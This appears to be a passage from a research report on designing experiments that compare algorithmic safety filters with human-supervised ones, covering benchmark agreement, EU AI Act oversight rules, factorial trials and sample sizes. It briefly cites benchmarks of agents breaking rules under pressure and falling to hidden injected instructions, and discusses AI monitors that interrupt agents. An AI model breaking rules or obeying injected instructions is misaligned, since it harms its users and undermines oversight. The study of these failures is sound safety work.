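Five safeguards form ten pairs. If simulated humans and trained operators put eight of those pairs in the same order, Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.6, but two random rankings would agree at least that well 12% of the time. With ten safeguards, the probability of a $\tau$ that high by chance falls below 1%. Checking simulated humans against trained operators therefore requires more safeguards than most studies compare. The check should also ignore swaps between safeguards whose results are practically equal.

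Good overall agreement can still hide a systematic error. In the earlier example of two filters, a test with a simulated supervisor who responded instantly would have favoured the filter that called the human supervisor too late. If the first tier eliminated the other filter, trained operators would never test it. The benchmark should advance a few randomly chosen low-ranked safeguards to find out what the earlier tiers wrongly reject.

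Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it requires. By this rule, a million simulated runs can't make up for missing data on how fast real supervisors respond.

### A universal benchmark or a reporting standard

Wang and colleagues argue that the field needs an evaluation standard that adapts to each domain, but not necessarily one universal benchmark. For their results to be comparable, studies would at least need to state what they protect, what counts as a hazard, how much exposure they had, when events happened, who could intervene and what counts as recovery. Each domain could keep its own definitions if it published them.

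A software agent's safety ranking can depend on the benchmark. Li and colleagues compared 12 AI models on four safety benchmarks and found that the rankings agreed no better than chance (0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.94). Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of misaligned behaviour on ODCV-Bench, which puts agents under pressure to break rules, but every attack against it succeeded on AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the agent's data. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on ODCV-Bench and the best on AgentDojo.

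The benchmarks may be sound even though their rankings disagree. Resisting hidden instructions and following rules under pressure may be different abilities, in which case no single score could represent both. InjecAgent, one of the four, could hardly rank the models because ten of them scored zero. Within AgentDojo, the rankings from four settings (banking, Slack, travel and a general workspace) agreed closely, with $\tau$ between 0.76 and 0.92, so rankings can carry over between settings when the type of hazard and the scoring stay the same. All of this evidence concerns AI models without human supervisors, and differences between supervisors would probably make the rankings disagree more.

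A reporting standard alone would not be enough, though. If one laboratory tests its filter on a quiet sidewalk and another on a busy crossing, readers can learn from perfect logs why the results differ, but not which filter is better. Li and colleagues want the community to agree on 8 to 10 representative benchmarks that everyone runs. For human supervision, a common log with a few shared tasks in each family seems most practical. Laboratories could add their own tasks, and the shared ones would allow their results to be compared.

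### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), the people responsible must, among other things, be able to understand what a system can and can't do and to interpret its output correctly. Compliance tests will probably range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting, according to the paper. Checklists are cheaper than experiments, which require expertise in user studies.

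*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the article into checks. One confirms that a human operator can take control at any time, and another assesses whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. The supervisor in the sidewalk example would pass the first check because nothing prevents her from taking control. Without the filter, she would still be 7 seconds too late to prevent the collision. The second check is more relevant to safety, but performing it properly requires knowing her response latency and the time budget.

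Article 14 sets no limit in seconds. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on human oversight, among other subjects. A draft appeared in August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists clauses on reaction timeframes, overload, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, tests for automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), and the transition to a safe state. These subjects overlap considerably with latency, workload and recovery.

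The public table of contents doesn't show whether any clause sets a numerical requirement. DIN describes the document as not specific to any sector, so a universal limit in seconds would make little sense. A requirement to state the time budget for each risk, and to show how often supervisors meet it, would work for both a delivery robot and a coding agent. The draft is not yet binding, and the public could comment on it until October 7, 2026. In the meantime, AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisory agency, offers practical recommendations on oversight. California already requires calls from emergency services to be answered within 30 seconds, but this limit covers how quickly someone picks up, not whether they can prevent a failure.

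Another draft, the logging part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), could help with the event log. The standards bodies released it for comment in May, but as of June neither this standard nor its international counterpart was final (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). If the final versions require timestamps for alerts, human actions and their effects, companies will already have to collect much of the data a benchmark needs.

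## How to compare algorithmic and hybrid safeguards in one experiment

Adding a supervisor to an algorithmic safeguard may prevent more failures, change nothing or cause new ones. To find out which, researchers have to test the algorithm with and without the supervisor, but few studies of people and AI systems do this.

### Why the question is open

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a small correction for small samples.

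| People and AI together, compared with | $g$ |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone, decision tasks only | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

In a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people on average did better with an AI system than without one, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). One of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. At classifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after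 seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Some of the average loss may be a statistical artefact, because the higher of two measured averages tends to be too high. If people and the AI system are equally good and each average has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the higher one will on average be about 1.1 points above the true value. An experiment on safeguards can avoid this by choosing its baseline in advance.

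The pattern seems to persist with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone ($g$ = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so these figures are less certain than they look. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI system alone, so the other 397 can't show whether the person added anything to it.

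Decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, resemble some kinds of supervision more than others. A user who approves or rejects a coding agent's requests is much like someone judging hotel reviews with an AI system's advice. A supervisor whose robot has an automatic brake is in a different position, because she can't overrule the brake when it is right. She can still add risk, for example by watching less closely or steering the robot into a new hazard. She may also have excellent judgment but add nothing because she has only 2 seconds to respond.

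The experiments also mostly measured average accuracy, whereas safety depends on rare failures. Vaccaro and colleagues note that including a person may be worthwhile even when the AI system is more accurate on average, if that person prevents rare but very serious errors. The meta-analysis therefore gives good reason to test the algorithm alone, but it does not predict well what a supervisor would add to a safety filter.

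### Four arms

The experiment switches two things on or off, the algorithm and the supervisor, which gives four arms:

| | Supervisor absent | Supervisor present |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm off** | Neither | Supervisor only |
| **Algorithm on** | Algorithm only | Both |

Statisticians call this a factorial design. According to *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, researchers often use it to evaluate several interventions in one study or to test whether they interact. Medicine has a reporting standard for it, *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, which modifies 16 of the 37 items in the general checklist for trials and adds one. Robotics researchers could adapt it instead of writing their own.

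All four arms are necessary. The "neither" arm shows how many hazards would end in failure without either safeguard. Researchers need the supervisor-only arm to tell whether the supervisor does worse when an algorithm is helping. The racing study by Oh and colleagues had a human driver in every group, so it covers only the two arms with a human (the right-hand column). Wu and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without a simulated human, but didn't also vary whether there was an algorithmic safeguard.

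Radpour cites medical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, and takes this to confirm that a person working with AI is more reliable than a person alone. That may well be right, but the comparison doesn't include the AI system working alone. If its error rate would have been 10%, the doctors made its results worse.

The machine, the scenarios and the seeded failures must be the same in every arm. *ReplayRCA* (2026) shows how a mismatch can make a result harder to interpret. It tests AI supervisors that watch software agents and can interrupt them. All the failing runs came from three weaker agents, while 18 of the 25 successful runs came from a stronger one. A supervisor could have scored well by recognising the agent's style and interrupting the weaker ones. This probably didn't happen, because the supervisors raised false alarms in 18% of their reviews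 of the stronger agent's successes and only 8% of their reviews of the others'. If each agent had contributed equal numbers of failures and successes, recognising the agent would not have helped.

A seeded fault doesn't always produce a hazard. *EAST* (2026), which injects faults into simulated robots, records separately whether the robot met the intended danger, whether it violated a safety requirement and whether it merely failed its task. A human supervisor who slows the robot near a driveway may prevent the hazard from arising, and discarding that trial would exclude some of her most effective supervision. The main analysis should therefore include every trial with a seeded fault, even if no hazard arose.

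### Who serves in which arm

The two arms without a supervisor have no participants, so researchers can run them on a computer. They should randomly assign participants to the other arms, separately for experienced and inexperienced operators. If participants could choose their arm, nervous ones might prefer to work with the filter, and researchers would then mistake the effects of nervousness for effects of the filter.

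Testing each person in both arms would save money, because it cancels out stable differences in skill and so requires fewer participants. But practice can affect results more than the treatment does. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, had 64 people identify letters with and without a supposed AI system. They responded 7 milliseconds faster with it (604 versus 611), but 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first (596 versus 619). Half started with the system and half without it, so practice affected both conditions equally.

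Alternating the order works less well if one arm changes how people behave in the other. Suppose 8% of hazards end in failure when supervisors start without the filter, but 12% do when supervisors lose the filter after an hour with it. Averaging over both orders gives 10%, which describes neither group. For the main comparison, each person should therefore serve in only one arm. A smaller group could switch arms halfway through to measure how the first arm affects behavior in the second.

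### A safeguard that does nothing

Participants in the letter experiment were told that an AI system was adjusting the task to their stress level, but the system did nothing. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had already found in two word-puzzle experiments that people expected to do better when they believed they had AI support, and afterwards still thought they had done better. Kloft and colleagues then tried to lower expectations by telling one group that the system had worsened task performance and increased users' stress, but the participants remained optimistic.

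It is less clear whether such beliefs change performance. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and told them in two of three conditions that AI was assisting it. Students expected to do better in those conditions, but their speed, accuracy and workload ratings didn't differ. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed an effect as small as the 7 milliseconds above.

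Believing that a filter is active may do harm by making a supervisor watch less closely. A fifth group should therefore supervise without a filter but be told that one is active. Comparing this group with the supervisor-only group measures the effect of the belief, and comparing it with the group that has both safeguards measures the effect of the filter itself.

A sham filter is harder to disguise than a sham mouse, because participants can tell it is fake when the robot drives into something without braking. The researchers could use hazards where a real filter would intervene only at the last moment, and compare the groups on the first few hazards. They should also ask participants afterwards what they believed. In the letter experiment, only 27 of 64 said they had fully believed in the system, although nothing had visibly gone wrong.

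### Tuning, unforeseen hazards and long sessions

A fair comparison sets equal budgets for the filter and the people it is compared with, such as the same number of practice scenarios and the same hours of engineering work on the filter and on the supervisor's display. Otherwise, developers may spend months tuning the filter but only ten minutes training the people. Equal budgets can shrink an apparent advantage. In one comparison with matched budgets, *EAST* exposed robots to the intended danger only 0.26 percentage points more often than a random method (95% confidence interval −2.03 to 2.62).

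The filter settings that work best alone may not work best with a human supervisor, who might prefer the filter to intervene later. The main comparison should still use the same settings in both arms, to avoid confusing the effect of the settings with that of the supervisor. A third arm could test settings chosen for use with a supervisor.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tests whether a separate safety layer prevents a collision when a simulated car approaches obstacles that its machine-learning software misses. To measure what a supervisor adds, researchers also need hazards that the safety layer wasn't built for, such as the wet pavement in the earlier example. They should report results for these hazards separately, because the more of them a test includes, the more it favours the hybrid safeguard over the algorithmic one.

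Sessions need to last long enough for attention to fade, because a supervisor who helps during the first twenty minutes may not help enough over a whole shift to justify the pay. If each participant faces 12 hazards in two hours, as suggested earlier, the researchers should spread them over the session, vary the intervals, and compare results from the first and last half hours.

### An invented result

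Suppose the four arms produce these failure rates:

| Arm | Hazards that end in failure | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 200 |
| Supervisor only | 8% | 80 |
| Algorithm only | 6% | 60 |
| Both | 4% | 40 |

The algorithm alone leaves 30% of the failures that would otherwise occur, and the supervisor alone leaves 40%. If their errors were independent, both together would leave 30% of 40%:

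$$p_{\text{independent}} = \frac{p_{\text{algorithm}} \cdot p_{\text{supervisor}}}{p_{\text{neither}}} = \frac{0.06 \times 0.08}{0.20} = 2.4\%$$

The actual rate is 4%, or 16 more failures per 1,000 hazards than if the two safeguards were independent. The supervisor alone prevents 120 of 200 failures (60%), but with the algorithm running, she prevents only 20 of the 60 it would leave (a third). The combination still performs better than the better of the two alone, unlike the average combination in the meta-analysis.

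The shortfall could have several causes. The hazards the algorithm misses may also be harder for the supervisor to catch, or she may pay less attention because she relies on the filter. The sham group can help distinguish these causes. If its failure rate is 8%, as in the supervisor-only arm, belief in a filter does no harm. If it is 13.3%, reduced attention alone could explain the whole shortfall, because $0.06 \times 0.133 / 0.20$ is 4%.

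The net gain of 20 could also mean that the supervisor rescues 28 runs and spoils 8 that the algorithm would have handled. In that case, a display that prevented the 8 mistakes would reduce the failure rate to 3.2%.

The supervisor reduces failures by 12 percentage points without the algorithm and by 2 points with it. Averaging the two effects, as factorial trials often do, would be a mistake here because the result, 7 points, applies to neither situation.

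Whether 2 points are worth a supervisor's salary depends on how often hazards occur. With $h$ hazards per robot-hour, $k$ robots per supervisor and a reduction in the failure rate of $\Delta$,

$$\text{supervisor hours per failure averted} = \frac{1}{h\,k\,\Delta}$$

If each robot meets one hazard every 20 hours and a supervisor watches four robots with the algorithm running, she averts one failure every $1/(0.05 \times 4 \times 0.02) = 250$ hours on average. Without the algorithm, she would avert one every 42 hours. At $30 an hour, each failure she averts with the algorithm running costs $7,500, which is cheap if the typical failure is a broken leg but expensive if it is a scratched panel.

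The mix of hazards affects this figure too. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 hazards were of kinds the filter wasn't built for, and the results split as follows:

| | Ordinary hazards (900) | Unforeseen hazards (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, algorithm only | 20 | 40 |
| Failures, both | 16 | 24 |

If only 1% of hazards on the street are unforeseen, the failure rate there is 2.6% with the algorithm alone and 2.0% with the algorithm and a supervisor. The gain falls to 0.6 percentage points, and averting one failure takes about 830 supervisor hours.

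### How many trials and people

Small failure rates require large experiments. To detect a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

trials. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% probability. For 4% and 6%, this gives

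$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0384 + 0.0564)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}860$$

By comparison, the *Synergistic Simplex* experiments used 10 runs per configuration. That may be enough for an almost deterministic scenario in which one system always crashes and another never does. But even if all 10 runs end safely, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

The algorithm-only arm needs no people, so the researchers can run it 100,000 times and treat its 6% as known. Only the uncertainty in the hybrid arm then remains:

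$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0384}{0.02^2} \approx 750$$

Trials by the same person are correlated. If each person completes 12 trials and the correlation is 0.1, the experiment needs $1 + 11 \times 0.1 = 2.1$ times as many trials, or about 1,580, which takes about 130 people.

This figure is somewhat optimistic, because it uses the random variation expected at a failure rate of 4%. A test of whether the rate differs from 6% also has to allow for the larger variation that would occur if the supervisor made no difference. The standard formula includes both:

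$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{0.06 \times 0.94} + 0.84\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96}\big)^2}{0.02^2} \approx 990$$

With the same correction for correlated trials, the hybrid arm needs 174 people. If the correlation is 0.2, it needs about 265, so a pilot study to estimate the correlation would be worthwhile.

With 174 people and the invented result, the 95% confidence interval for the supervisor's contribution would run from about 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. Averting one failure would therefore take between 155 and 640 hours. If the supervisor-only arm also had 174 people, the failure rate with both safeguards would be between 1.15 and 2.4 times what independence predicts. That range is enough to reject independence, but too wide to show precisely how far the result falls short of it.

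A simulator allows a more efficient design. The researchers can save the state just before each hazard and run the same hazard twice, once with the supervisor and once without. Only the runs that she rescues or spoils then matter. If she rescues a share $r$ of all hazards and spoils a share $s$, the number of pairs is about

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{r+s} + 0.84\sqrt{r+s-(r-s)^2}\big)^2}{(r-s)^2}$$

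This comes to 390 if she rescues 2% and spoils none, and about 700 if she rescues 2.8% and spoils 0.8%. Both are well below 990 before the correction for correlated trials. The design requires a simulator that can restore every detail of the situation. It also leaves out the effect of anything the supervisor did before the saved moment, such as slowing down.

Running one scenario 100,000 times gives a precise failure rate for that scenario only. An experiment with 20 street layouts has a sample of 20 layouts, no matter how many times researchers run each one. They should therefore use part of the budget to test more scenarios.

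### Analysing the results

A mixed model can account for both people and scenarios. It is a regression that estimates the effects of the safeguards while allowing each person and each scenario to have a different baseline. For person $i$ in scenario $j$,

$$\log p_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 A S + u_i + v_j$$

$A$ is 1 if the algorithm is on, and $S$ is 1 if the supervisor is present; each is 0 otherwise. The terms $u_i$ and $v_j$ represent how much better or worse than average person $i$ and scenario $j$ are, and $u_i$ drops out when nobody supervises. Kloft and colleagues also gave each participant a separate baseline, and they included a term for the first or second half of the experiment. Here, each hazard's position in the session would take the place of the term for halves.

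Because the model uses the logarithm of the failure rate, $\beta_3$ is zero if the two safeguards work independently. In the invented result, ignoring differences between people and scenarios, $\beta_3$ is $\log(4/2.4) = 0.51$. The more common logistic model uses the odds of failure instead. Its interaction term wouldn't be exactly zero even if the safeguards worked independently, so researchers who prefer it should convert its estimates back into failure rates before judging whether the safeguards overlap.

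A company may instead want to know whether it can safely remove the supervisor. As with the two racing filters, a non-significant difference is not enough to show this. The company needs a non-inferiority test, in which it sets the largest acceptable increase in failures beforehand and checks whether the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If the company would accept 1 extra failure per 100 hazards, the interval above (0.8 to 3.2) doesn't justify removing her. Strict limits require many trials. If both arms truly had a failure rate of 4%, ruling out an increase of 1 percentage point with 80% probability would take about 6,000 trials per arm, before any correction for correlated trials.

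Safety and workload belong on one chart. The researchers can vary how many robots each person supervises and plot the failure rate against the supervisor's time. In the invented example, the points might be these:

| Robots per supervisor | Supervisor hours per 100 robot-hours | Failure rate | Hours per additional failure averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0 | 6.0% | – |
| 8 | 12.5 | 4.8% | 208 |
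| 4 | 25 | 4.0% | 313 |
| 2 | 50 | 3.7% | 1,667 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.6% | 10,000 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Going from eight robots per supervisor to four takes about 310 hours for each additional failure averted, while going from two to one takes 10,000. An average over the whole range would hide this difference. If another filter has a lower failure rate at every staffing level, it is better whatever supervisors cost. If the two curves cross, the choice depends on wages and on how much harm a failure causes.

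Each point on the curve also needs workload ratings and a test of situation awareness, because we can't predict how the filter will affect workload from the mixed findings that Vasta and Biondi report. Measuring the curve precisely would take many participants. With 174 people per point, each failure rate would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the experiment couldn't distinguish 3.7% from 4.0%.

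### Cost, ethics and moving targets

Three groups of 174 people (supervisor only, both, and sham) make 522 participants. With an hour of training and a two-hour session each, they would work for 1,566 hours. A large company or a group of laboratories could afford this, but most doctoral students could not. At a realistic rate of one hazard every five hours of supervision, 12 hazards per person would take over 31,000 hours in total and cost far more. Leaving out the sham group would make the experiment cheaper, but researchers would not know whether reliance on the filter causes the shortfall.

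The "neither" arm is unethical on a public sidewalk because researchers would be planting hazards in front of a robot with no safeguard. A sham filter is unethical there too. Researchers should run both arms in a simulator or on a closed course with foam obstacles. On the street, they could compare the algorithm alone with both safeguards together, but only if simulator results suggest that the algorithm alone is safe enough, and with a rule for stopping early if there are too many failures. Deceiving participants about the filter also requires an ethics review and a full explanation afterwards. Kloft and colleagues asked participants for consent again after revealing the deception.

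People also learn what to expect when they face twelve hazards in two hours. The first hazard is the most realistic, but if the researchers analysed only that one and 7 of the 174 people failed, the confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 1.6% to 8%. Giving each person four hazards instead of twelve would require fewer trials in total (about 1,290 instead of 2,090), because trials by the same person are correlated, but more people (323 instead of 174). That may be the better choice where training is cheap and sessions are expensive.

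Developers may improve the algorithm before the last participant finishes. Changing it during the experiment would ruin the comparison, so the researchers have to freeze one version and record it in the event log described earlier. They can still test every new version in the two arms that need no people, which takes only computing time. The hybrid arm is harder to update because supervisors adapt to the filter they work with. If a new version halves the algorithm-only failure rate to 3% and supervisors still prevent a third of the remaining failures, the hybrid failure rate is 2%. But supervisors might also become even less vigilant and prevent almost none of them.

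Better algorithms also require a larger next experiment. Distinguishing a rate of 2% from a known 3% takes about 2,040 independent trials, or nearly 360 people with 12 correlated trials each, roughly twice as many as before. Researchers could save some of this effort by first checking which hazards the new version still fails to handle. If these are fewer but of the same kinds as before, a small group of new supervisors may be enough to check whether the old result holds. If they are of a new kind, the old result is weak evidence of whether a supervisor would catch them.
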